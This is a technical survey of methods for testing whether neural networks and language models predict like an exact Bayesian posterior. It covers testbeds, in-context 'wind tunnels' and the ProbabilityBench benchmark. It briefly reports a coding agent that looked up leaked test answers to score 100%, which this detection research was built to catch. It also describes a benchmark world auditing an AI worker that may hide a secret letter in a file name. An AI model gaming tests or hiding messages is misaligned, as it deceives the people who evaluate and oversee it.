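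The best agent, which uses Langevin sampling, is not the posterior agent either. With unlimited computation, it would reach the exact posterior only if it used the right prior over weights. Its prior variance is printed as λT/(D√ρ), where λ is a tuned constant and T is the size of the training set, so with everything else fixed, the variance grows in proportion to the number of examples. A prior describes beliefs held before seeing the data and should not depend on how many examples follow, though the formula may compensate for some scaling elsewhere in the code. In 100 dimensions, Osband and colleagues improved this agent's results by allowing the tuning to double the variance. Its loss of 0.947 is therefore only an upper limit on the posterior agent's loss, apart from sampling error.

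### Runs since 2022

The most direct successor is the 2026 testbed by Reason and colleagues, which trains agents on 24 examples and compares them with an approximate posterior agent. Marginal KL losses differ widely between the agents.

| Agent | Marginal KL loss | Excess over reference |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior agent | 0.171 | – |
| Laplace approximation (independent weights) | 0.269 | 0.098 |
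| Bayes by Backprop | 0.362 | 0.191 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.406 | 0.235 |
| Dropout | 0.478 | 0.307 |

The Laplace approximation trains one network and then fits a Gaussian around its weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises nearby. It does best of these four, even in the simple version that ignores correlations between weights.

These results do not contradict the equal marginal losses reported in 2022, because the tests differ. In the newer version, half of the test inputs come from a cluster without training data, and no training set is large. Overconfidence in that cluster raises an agent's marginal loss. In the Neural Testbed, training and test inputs have the same distribution, and many training sets are large enough for any reasonable agent to do well. The finding that all methods are equal on marginal predictions therefore applies to tuned agents on familiar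 inputs. The newer comparison has no tuned single network, however, so it does not show whether the ensemble would beat one.

Researchers have also used the testbed to try out methods before applying them to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) studied how to choose which examples to label. Their synthetic version of this problem had ten-dimensional inputs, a temperature of 0.1 and 200 available examples.

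One of their rules picks the example whose label should be most informative about the index z. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions for each z. Suppose an agent's average prediction is 50% for each of two examples. For the first, every z gives 50%, so the score is zero and the label would provide no information about z. For the second, half of the values of z give 90% and the rest give 10%, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A rule that uses only the average prediction cannot distinguish the two, so it uses labels on examples that are merely noisy.

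On the synthetic problems, an epinet with this rule needed far fewer labels than a baseline that chose examples at random. It also did better than an ensemble, which did better than dropout. The same order held when Osband and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million weights, on a set of sentence-pair problems called MNLI. On average across the classification tasks of GLUE, the language benchmark that includes MNLI, the epinet matched the baseline's full-data performance with half the labels. The baseline was demanding because it used the best of many training settings and the best stopping point in hindsight.

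The benefit depended on using the epinet to choose examples. With randomly chosen examples, the epinet did much worse, and on many tasks it never reached the baseline's final performance. BERT also needed many fewer labels with ensembles or dropout, so the epinet's main advantage there is that it takes less compute. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) later used BERT with an epinet to choose training examples in languages with little labelled text.

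Newer comparisons for language models do not always use joint scores. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) compares ways of estimating uncertainty when fine-tuning models that handle both text and images, including dropout, ensembles, Laplace approximations and BLoB, a descendant of Bayes by Backprop. It reports accuracy and calibration error, among other results. When the models were trained on one kind of logic puzzle and tested on another, BLoB reached an accuracy of 74.0%, against 65.2% for the ensemble and 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the puzzles were swapped, the three methods were within a percentage point of each other. BLoB's lead in one direction is not evidence that Bayes by Backprop has overcome the weakness found in 2022, which appeared only when the agents had to predict ten labels together.

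## Testing networks that learn in context

Unlike the agents in the last section, an in-context network trains only once, on many environments from one prior, and then takes the examples from each new environment as input. Because its training covers many draws from the prior, a tester can check whether its predictions match those of the exact posterior.

### Why training leads towards the exact posterior

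Take one set of examples, c, and one new input, x. Many different environments could have produced c. Let p(y) be the fraction of those cases in which the new label turns out to be y. By Bayes' rule, p is the posterior agent's prediction. If the network outputs the probabilities q(y), its average log loss in these cases is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

As with the KL loss earlier, only the last term depends on the network, and it is zero only if q equals p. This holds for every c and x, so the exact posterior's prediction is the unique optimum, and any excess training loss is the network's average distance from that prediction. Fan (2026) calls this excess the "Bayes gap" in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

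A single in-context network can also make joint predictions. In the earlier coin example, where the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 and one flip has come up heads, the posterior agent gives the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads. If we add that head to the input, the chance of heads on the following flip rises to 0.765. Multiplying the two gives 0.52, the correct joint probability that both flips are heads. Scoring a network at every position in a sequence therefore tests its joint predictions too.

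The experimenter picks a prior whose posterior can be computed, then compares the trained network's predictions on new environments with the exact posterior predictions.

Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea in practice. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* showed that these networks can approximate the posterior predictions of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than standard methods. The prior can be any distribution one can sample from. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists applications including tabular data, causal inference and Bayesian optimisation (choosing which expensive experiment to run next). Users usually have no exact posterior to check against, so evidence about the networks' accuracy has to come from simpler problems.

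### Wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call their tests "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the environment is a bijection, a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network receives pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. Outputs already used are impossible and the rest are equally likely, so at position k the correct prediction has an entropy of log₂(20 − k + 1) bits.

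| Position k | Outputs still possible | Correct entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 17 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.00 |

Memorisation cannot help, because there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections and training covers only about ten million sequences. On 2,000 new bijections, a transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits, where entropy error is the absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the correct entropy.

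Two different predictions can have the same entropy. At position 19, a network that split its probability evenly between two outputs it had already seen would have the right entropy, 1 bit, but assign the true label zero probability. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report KL divergences from the exact prediction, which are 0.00082 nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.00011 nats in a second task, described below.

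These KL figures conflict with the total variation distances in the same table, which are 0.027 for the bijections and 0.018 for the other task. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance can't exceed √(KL/2), which is 0.020 for the bijections and 0.007 for the other task. Leaving out the usual factor of one half in the distance would explain the first discrepancy but not the second. If the distances are right, the KL divergences must be at least 0.0015 and 0.0006 nats. Those are still small, so the network is probably close to the posterior, though not as close as the printed KL figures suggest.

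There is also some doubt about which sequences the average covers. According to the task description, inputs never repeat, but the results include a separate entry for repeated inputs. An MLP, a plain feed-forward network, had an entropy error of 1.85 bits, which is what uniform guessing among all 20 outputs would score if inputs were drawn with replacement. Without repeats, guessing would score 1.11 bits. So the MLP apparently learned nothing, and about a third of the positions were probably repeats, where the transformer only had to copy an earlier answer. The transformer's error on new inputs could then be 50% higher than the average.

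#### Hidden Markov models

The second task uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. Suppose a machine stays in its current state, A or B, with probability 0.9 at each step, and shows a red light with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. If both states are equally likely at first, a red light raises the probability of A to 0.8. One step later the machine may have switched, so the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of another red light is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

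This calculation is called filtering, and it requires the numbers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues use models with five states and five symbols, and start each prompt with a header that encodes all the transition and emission probabilities. The network therefore has to track only the current state. Success on this task is evidence of filtering under known rules, but not of learning an environment from data.

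On sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, the entropy error averaged 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50. These averages suggest that the error jumps after position 20, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the growth as smooth and take it as strong evidence that the network applies one rule at every position. If the network reads from left to right, its predictions for the first 20 symbols do not depend on the sequence's length, so the error at positions 21 to 30 must average about 0.037 bits, 500 times the average over the first 20. One possible reason is that the network uses a separate learned vector for each position, in which case training on 20 symbols would leave the later vectors untrained.

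A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50, so a good score at the trained length is weak evidence about longer sequences. *Universal priors* (2026) also found that a trained transformer was very close to an exact Bayesian estimator. It models the transformer's behaviour on longer inputs as a posterior that weights the evidence differently.

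#### Regression and the comparison of architectures

In the regression task, the network sees six noisy examples of a linear function with three weights and predicts a seventh label. Its KL divergence from the exact prediction was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for an MLP. For a Gaussian prediction, 0.034 nats corresponds to a mean that is off by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a respectable approximation but much looser than in the bijection task.

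Agarwal and colleagues also compared four architectures. The LSTM is an older recurrent network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Mamba is a newer design, and what its memory keeps depends more on the input. The comparison includes a recall task, in which the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must then name the partner of a given symbol.

| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
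|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

They conclude that Bayesian inference has three components and that only transformers perform all three. An LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed, Mamba can also update a belief about a changing state, and a transformer can do both and look up any earlier item by its content.

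The hidden Markov column is weak evidence for this. The transformer's error there is 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ bits of the other transformer on the same task. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the better one was optimised for the task. They report that both have about 2.7 million weights, but the layer sizes they print for the better one imply about 7 million. Whether size or tuning caused the difference, the effect is far larger than the factor of two by which Mamba beats the weaker transformer. The LSTM might also improve with more weights or tuning, and Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to what each architecture learned under standard training.

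### When the network has to learn the environment

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, removed the header, so their networks have to infer the environment's parameters from the sequence itself. They trained one network on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tested both on the two-bias coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on the two-bias prior was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two exact posteriors was 2.290 bits, so each network had learned its own prior very accurately.

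In a harder family, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two options and one with eight, and the two values change independently. Each sequence uses a new random assignment of symbols to pairs. A predictor that discovers the pairs can learn much faster, because it estimates two small tables of probabilities instead of one large one. The following losses after 1,024 symbols are relative to a predictor that knows the true environment.

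| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, two layers (two runs) | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Exact posterior that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Transformer, eight layers (two runs) | 0.040, 0.040 |
| Exact posterior | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that does not account for the pairs, while the eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum. The larger networks also trained on more sequences, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of more training.

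Feder and Urbanke then used the exact posterior to predict how the networks would behave in situations that the training loss doesn't directly measure. In one test, they shuffled the symbols of a 64-symbol family whose assignment had been fixed during training. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can never fully recover from this, and they calculated that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. In another test, they measured how much the order of the symbols helps in a family where copying earlier continuations improves prediction. At one setting, the benefit after 64 symbols was 0.262 bits for the exact predictor and 0.263 for the transformer, with standard errors of nearly 0.03.

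Making the same mistakes as the exact posterior is stronger evidence that a network computes that posterior than scoring well is. Even so, Feder and Urbanke caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". The network may produce the same outputs in another way.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

A learner may also have to work out what kind of rule it is facing. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests this with 16 symbols. The rule is a rotation in half of the environments and an arbitrary bijection in the other half. A rotation adds a fixed number to the input and wraps around after 15.

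Suppose the first k pairs all fit one rotation. There are 16 rotations and the first pair determines which one applies, so the likelihood of the data under rotations is 1/16 for any k. Under arbitrary bijections it is 1/16 for one pair, 1/(16 × 15) for two and 1/(16 × 15 × 14) for three. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of a rotation is 0.5 after one pair, 15/16 = 0.938 after two and 210/211 = 0.995 after three. After three pairs, the correct prediction for the fourth output has an entropy of 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for someone who knows only that the rule is a bijection.

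A transformer with 2.8 million weights had an entropy error of 0.12 bits on this task, and one with 152 million had an error of 0.005. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every episode and added a header that gave their order. This does not affect the exact posterior, because the header contains everything needed to undo the relabelling. But the network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17. A predictor that rules out used outputs but never considers rotations would have an error of about 1.27 bits, so the smaller network had evidently learned only to rule out used outputs.

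Further experiments narrowed down the cause. With one arbitrary relabelling kept for all episodes, the error was 0.009 bits, so unfamiliar symbols are not the obstacle. A network trained only to decode the header reached 100% accuracy, but one trained to decode it and then add a number reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The difficulty seems to be connecting arithmetic to labels that keep changing. Changing labels alone need not cause failure, since Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer networks handled them on a task without arithmetic.

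Dalal and colleagues had more success with involutions, bijections that swap symbols in pairs. If 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3, and one can check this without knowing what the symbols mean. Seeing two fresh pairs raises the probability of an involution only to 0.55, but one confirmed swap raises it to 0.95. The entropy error was 0.011 bits with ordinary numbers and 0.009 bits with symbols relabelled in every episode. However, the swaps appeared at regular positions in the sequences, and they note that a random order would rule out shortcuts based on position.

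They also had networks distinguish involutions from bijections made of three-symbol cycles. The error in the probability of each class was only about 0.001, but a single check determines the class, so this probability is easy to get right. The entropy error on the same task was 0.077 bits.

The networks failed on some arithmetic rules even without relabelling. For rules of the form ax + b modulo 17, the error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the calculation, since finding a requires a division. But they did not try the gradual curriculum or longer training that had helped with rotations. Without the curriculum, even the rotation network made no progress on model selection for 80,000 steps. They report similar failures for polynomials of degree two to five, but these failures are harder to interpret because a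 quadratic modulo 17 always gives some outputs twice, so a single repeated output rules out a bijection.

### Recovering the belief behind the predictions

The tests so far compare predictions, but different beliefs can give the same prediction, as with the earlier pair of coins that both had a 50% chance of heads. An in-context network is a single set of weights, so it has no separate members whose disagreement we could inspect, as an ensemble does. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover such a network's belief with predictive Monte Carlo, which works as follows for a coin.

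1. Give the network some observed flips.
2. Draw the next flip from the network's prediction, add it to the input, and repeat several hundred times.
3. Record the fraction of heads in the completed sequence.
4. Start again from the same observed flips, many times over, and plot the recorded fractions.

The plot approximates the network's posterior for the coin's bias. Starting from an empty input gives its prior.

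The method works because the network updates its predictions on its own draws. If a network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases is shown 5 heads in 32 flips, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 6/34, or 0.176. If the next draw is heads, the probability rises to 7/35 = 0.2, and if it is tails, it falls to 6/35 = 0.171. Early draws therefore push each continuation towards its own long-run frequency. The exact posterior for this coin has a standard deviation of 0.064. A network that kept predicting 0.176 whatever it drew would produce fractions with a standard deviation of only about 0.017 after 450 draws, so the plot would show its overconfidence. Aswadi and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of this length, and the recovered prior and posterior both closely followed the exact ones.

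They argue that comparing predictions can never establish this, because different posteriors can give identical predictions. That is true of predictions after a fixed set of inputs, but correct predictions after every possible sequence would determine the whole joint distribution, and with it the belief about the bias. Predictive Monte Carlo itself uses only next-label predictions, made after sequences that the network generates. It is in effect a joint test of very high order, expressed as a distribution over environments.

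The method also relies on an assumption that is difficult to check. For coins, the order of the flips must not affect the probability the network gives to a sequence, at least in the long run. A weaker requirement is that the current prediction equals the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their probabilities. The exact predictor meets this requirement, since 0.176 × 0.2 + 0.824 × 0.171 = 0.176. Aswadi and colleagues cite work showing that TabPFN, a widely used prior-data fitted network for tables, violates it. They did not verify the assumption for their own networks, and rely instead on the agreement with known posteriors. In one regression experiment with unfamiliar inputs, the recovered distribution matched neither of the posteriors they compared it with. They could not tell whether the network held some other belief or the method had failed.

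### How many environments the network trains on

The wind tunnels draw a new environment for every training sequence. If the training environments instead come from a finite list, the theorem applies with a prior restricted to that list. The optimal network then predicts as if every new environment were one of those it was trained on.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a list of M linear functions, with eight weights each, from a Gaussian prior. They trained transformers on noisy examples from these functions and compared the networks with two exact predictors. The first uses the list as its prior and averages the listed functions, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, which is optimal for the full Gaussian prior.

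The two predictors can disagree no matter how much data they have. Suppose there is one weight, the list contains only 1 and −0.5, and the true weight is 0.6. As the number of examples grows, the list-based predictor settles on 1, the closest entry, while ridge regression converges to 0.6.

With up to about 64 functions, the transformers behaved like the list-based predictor and did poorly on new functions. As the list grew, their behaviour moved closer to ridge regression. The effect of additional training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below that point, training on more sequences per function could make a network behave more like the list-based predictor again. Above it, the additional training brought the network closer to ridge regression, although the list-based predictor would have had a lower training loss.

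So networks trained on long lists generalised well because they did not reach the optimum for their own training. Raventós and colleagues found that these networks did better on new functions than even the best blurred version of the list, so having stored such a version would not explain their performance. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it. The architecture and the training procedure seem to favour the simpler rule, much as an additional prior would.

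Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in the beliefs they recovered for regression, Markov chains and draws from an urn with 12 kinds of ball. With only a few training environments, the recovered prior was concentrated on those environments. With more, the recovered posterior moved towards the one implied by the full prior. In the urn experiment, this change was visible in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions for the same prompts. Networks trained on 32 regression functions first came close to the full prior's posterior, then with longer training moved towards the posterior implied by those 32 functions alone.

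A tester should report how many distinct environments the network trained on, and score it both on those environments and on new ones drawn from the prior. A network trained on only a few environments can look perfect on them and still fail on new ones.

Even with unlimited draws, the network learns only one prior. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) address this by placing several example datasets from the relevant prior before the new dataset, so that the network can infer the prior as well as the environment. In their tests, the network's predictions matched those of Bayesian predictors given the correct prior, including for some priors outside the training range.

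## Testing language models on text with known probabilities

The networks in the last section learned a prior that the experimenter had chosen. A commercial language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so nobody can write down its prior, and testers can rarely retrain it. They can still describe artificial cases in ordinary prose, put some labelled examples in the prompt, and compare the model's probability for a new case with the true probability. ProbabilityBench, released in October 2026 by Dai and colleagues, works this way.

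### From hidden factors to an exact probability

Each ProbabilityBench world has factors with a known joint distribution. A fixed rule turns these factors into a yes-or-no outcome. A memo describes only some of the factors. Someone who knew every factor could predict the outcome with certainty, so all the uncertainty comes from the factors the memo omits.

Suppose a ferry company cancels a sailing if at least two of three things are true: the wind is strong (probability 0.4), the engine has a fault (0.2), and the captain is cautious (0.3). The three are independent. If a memo reports strong wind and mentions nothing else, four states are possible, because the engine may or may not have a fault and the captain may or may not be cautious.

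| Engine | Captain | Probability of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cautious | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024 | Cancelled |
| Fault | Not cautious | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056 | Cancelled |
| No fault | Cautious | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.096 | Cancelled |
| No fault | Not cautious | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 | Sails |

The exact probability of a cancellation given the memo is the total probability of the states that fit the memo and end in a cancellation, divided by the total probability of all states that fit the memo. This gives 0.176/0.4 = 0.44. If the memo reports light wind, the probability is 0.06.

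These numbers also give the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve from the memos. Both probabilities are below one half, so the best guess is always that the ferry sails, and this guess is wrong 0.4 × 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 21.2% of the time. If the memo also reported the state of the engine, the Bayes error would fall to 13.2%. Dai and colleagues control difficulty this way, using three versions of each world that hide progressively more.

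### Keeping the probability when attributes become text

Turning a list of attributes into prose could change the right answer. Dai and colleagues prove that it does not if the text meets two conditions:

- The wording depends only on the attributes that the memo is supposed to show, apart from stylistic variation unrelated to the case.
- A reader can recover all of those attributes from the text.

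The first condition rules out leaks. If the ferry memo included the sentence "the captain has asked for another forecast" only when the captain was cautious, that sentence would raise the probability of cancellation in strong wind from 0.44 to 1. The second condition rules out lost information. If the memo used the word "breezy" for every strong wind and half of the light ones, the right probability for a breezy day would be (0.176 + 0.018)/(0.4 + 0.3), or 0.28, and the tester's 0.44 would be wrong.

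ProbabilityBench meets both conditions by using one fixed phrase for each attribute value. Memos written by a language model would be more natural, but the tester would have to check that they still met the conditions.

### The peer-review and credit worlds

In the peer-review world, a submission has eight quality factors, such as novelty, technical validity and supporting evidence, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Their weights depend on whether the paper is theoretical, empirical or applied. A submission is accepted if its weighted score is at least 11.5 after a random adjustment and it has no serious flaw in validity. The adjustment is a whole number that represents differences between reviewing committees and never appears in the memo. It is zero 72% of the time, positive 14% and negative 14%.

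The submission from the first section with an 86% chance of acceptance is a theoretical paper with a sound argument and strong evidence, but little novelty and narrow interest. Its weighted score is 12.0, so it is accepted unless the adjustment is negative. Its chance of acceptance is therefore 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86.

In the credit world, a company defaults if its cash and access to refinancing, plus a random adjustment, fall short of its debt payments. One memo describes a healthcare company in a recession, with strong cash flow but poor access to refinancing. The memo omits the company's cash reserves and the size of the loan repayments due. Summing over the possible values of these two factors and the adjustment gives a 12.3% probability of default. Almost nine tenths of that comes from one combination, small reserves with large repayments, which has a probability of 11% and leads to default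 97% of the time.

The third world is a security audit of an AI worker that may have hidden a secret letter in a file name. Memos in all three worlds also contain eight irrelevant details, such as page counts, and the model has to work out from the examples that these details don't matter.

### Sixteen models with 25 examples

Dai and colleagues tested 16 models on the middle difficulty level of each world. Every prompt contained 25 memos with their outcomes, followed by a new memo. They used 300 new cases per world for each of three random seeds. Eight models were ordinary generative models, and eight were "decision models" such as Jev. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) describes decision models as systems that return a probability for each allowed answer in one call, without generating text.

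GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL loss in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models were often the better value. Counting each world separately, 14 models had no rival with both a lower price and a lower loss, and ten of those were decision models.

The ranking depends partly on how extreme answers are scored. An answer of zero for something that can happen has an infinite KL loss, so Dai and colleagues limited all answers to between 0.001 and 0.999. This changed 731 of the 2,700 answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of these may have been right, because the true probability in the audit world is often zero. But if the true probability is 0.5, an answer of zero has a loss of 2.8 nats with this limit and only 1.6 nats with a limit of 0.01. A tester should check whether the ranking changes with a different limit.

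### More examples do not reliably help

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 50 for Jev and a generative model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with 500 cases per seed. The average KL losses in peer review were as follows.

| Model | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |

The predictor from the first section, which gives every submission the base rate of 24.1%, has a loss of 0.517 bits, or 0.358 nats. This is the outcome's entropy of 0.797 bits minus the 0.280 bits that remain after reading the memo. An agent that ignored the memos and reported the share of acceptances among its 50 examples would have a slightly higher loss, about 0.37 nats. With 50 examples, Luna's loss was higher still, although it was much lower with none.

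In the credit world, both models improved with more examples. In the audit world, Jev hardly changed and Luna did best with no examples. Luna's results varied a lot between seeds, so the exact size of the increase in peer review is uncertain.

More data can't raise the posterior agent's loss on average over the prior, but in a single environment a sensible learner can get worse for a while if its initial guesses happened to be close to the truth. That seems a weak explanation for a model that ends up doing worse than predicting the base rate. Luna more likely updated too strongly on a few noisy outcomes and became overconfident, though the experiment does not test this.

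Other experiments have found similar patterns. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) found that adding examples to short prompts usually raised both accuracy and calibration error. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that the performance of Llama 3.3 70B dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more.

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compares language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a successor to TabPFN, on real tabular data. It measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The language models gained little after 16 examples, and GLM-4.7 Flash fell from 0.748 at 16 examples to 0.723 at 64. TabPFN-3 Plus rose from 0.696 at four examples to 0.845 at 64, so the data contained useful information that the language models failed to use. This measure covers only ranking, and a model can rank cases well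 while stating inaccurate probabilities.

### Using the known truth to test the measuring tools

Dai and colleagues also checked whether calibration metrics are accurate, by scoring the true probabilities as if they were a model's answers.

One such metric is multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration within many overlapping groups of cases. In peer review, there were 53 groups plus the whole population, each divided into ten ranges of predicted probability. The error is the largest gap across all of these, after weighting each gap by how common its cases are. The true probabilities have an error of zero, but their estimated error was positive at every sample size tested because the estimate takes the largest of many noisy gaps. Similarly, a fair coin flipped 100 times lands about four heads away from 50 on average, but among 500 such coins, the furthest is typically about 16 away.

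Sharma and colleagues deal with the same problem in ordinary calibration error by estimating how large the error would be for a perfectly calibrated model. They keep the model's stated confidences, simulate outcomes with those probabilities 200 times, and compute the average error. The model's actual error divided by this average should be about 1 if the model is calibrated, but can reach about 1.5 by chance. Almost every model they tested had an error above this average on almost every question.

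Estimates of the Bayes error were also poor. The standard method compares the outcomes of similar cases and assumes that any disagreement between near-identical cases is noise. But the peer-review world has 19,683 combinations of factors, so even with 4,000 samples the nearest neighbour is often quite different. The estimated ranges often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially in the easiest version of each world, where that error is only about 3%. Leaving out the irrelevant details reduced the problem there but did not remove it. Someone who trusted such an estimate could conclude that a mediocre model had no room to improve.

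A third check examined methods that collect several labels for each input and treat the fraction of positive labels as its probability. If the true probability is always 0.5, two labels per input give fractions of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the probabilities seem to vary when they don't. In the credit world, a predictor fitted to pairs of labels was within 0.017 of the distribution of observed fractions but 0.144 away from the distribution of true probabilities. Two labels per input are still enough for the second-order method of Ciosek and colleagues, which does not need the whole distribution.

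Researchers can also use known probabilities to detect cheating. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the test answers while it wrote a prediction program. One program for the credit world looked up the answers and scored 100% on 500 cases. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that a predictor could reach using only the memos.

### One rule per world

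Each world is a single environment, because the three seeds produce new cases but leave the weights and threshold unchanged. The whole benchmark therefore covers only three environments. It also has no prior over rules, and therefore no posterior agent. Fifty noisy outcomes can't determine how eight factors combine, so even an ideal learner would have some KL loss. Nobody knows how much, so Jev's 0.203 could be close to the best possible or far from it.

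A tester could fix this by drawing new weights for every trial from a known distribution. The class probabilities would still be exact for each draw, and the tester could approximate the posterior agent with a large bank of possible weights, as Reason and colleagues did with random networks.

ProbabilityBench words each attribute in only one way, so it cannot detect another weakness, sensitivity to wording. When Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule for assigning priorities to customer-support tickets without changing its meaning, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. They also removed a line from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still put 89% of its probability on one level, on average. ProbabilityBench can detect this kind of overconfidence.

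### Background knowledge as an unknown prior

Luna's loss was 0.199 without any example outcomes from this world, far better than the base rate's 0.358. This is probably because the invented rule resembles real peer review, in which sound papers with good evidence tend to be accepted. Luna's general knowledge acted as a prior, so the score depends partly on how well that prior matched the designers' choices.

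Coin flips show how an unknown prior complicates the scoring. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every language model tested initially favoured heads. Suppose one model starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and another starts as if it had already seen seven heads in ten flips. Both then see flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

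| Flips seen | Uniform prior | Prior favouring heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.336 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.304 |

Like the second gardener in the first section, the second model follows Bayes' rule but would score worse because of its prior. If the prior is the only problem, the gap between the two predictions closes as evidence accumulates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the deviation they saw came from the models' priors. But Bayes' rule fitted the models' behaviour better when older flips gradually lost weight, and a learner that discounts older flips never fully settles on the bias of a fixed coin. Discounting may have been reasonable in that experiment, because the coin's bias changed halfway through.

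In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a different error in seven open models. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often overshot, predicting close to 0 or 1 when the evidence supported a more moderate probability. This looks like faulty updating, though a strange prior could also explain it. A model whose prior allows only coins that land heads 10% or 90% of the time would be correct, given that prior, to predict a 10% chance of heads after seeing 25 heads in 100 flips.

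The ambiguity remains even with an exact reference. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, enumerated 86 million short computer programs, gave shorter ones more prior weight, and calculated the exact posterior for the output of an unknown program. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. Yet of the 46 model configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the posterior than a predictor that chose each symbol uniformly at random. The prompts did not describe the programs or their prior, so Ozelim and Zenil caution that the gap reflects both a model's ability to update and its default assumptions. They call for a control experiment that discloses the generator to the models.

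Another approach is to make background knowledge useless. Samanta and colleagues replaced film titles with anonymous labels, so that models had to infer a viewer's taste from ratings alone. The same method would work in ProbabilityBench, since replacing "novelty" with "factor A" leaves every probability unchanged. The difference in a model's scores between the two versions would show how much it relies on background knowledge.

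Models are often overconfident in that knowledge. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate real population statistics with 95% intervals, which contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. A model that used such narrow intervals as its prior would learn too slowly from new examples.

### Tests that state the probabilities

An older type of test avoids the problem of the unknown prior by putting all the necessary probabilities in the text. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) introduced one such dataset, BLInD. In one example, event G has a probability of 40%, and event P has a probability of 22% if G is true and 87% if G is false. The probability of P is therefore 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.61. BLInD's questions describe up to ten events using fixed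 templates. *QUITE* (2024) offers similar problems in more varied language.

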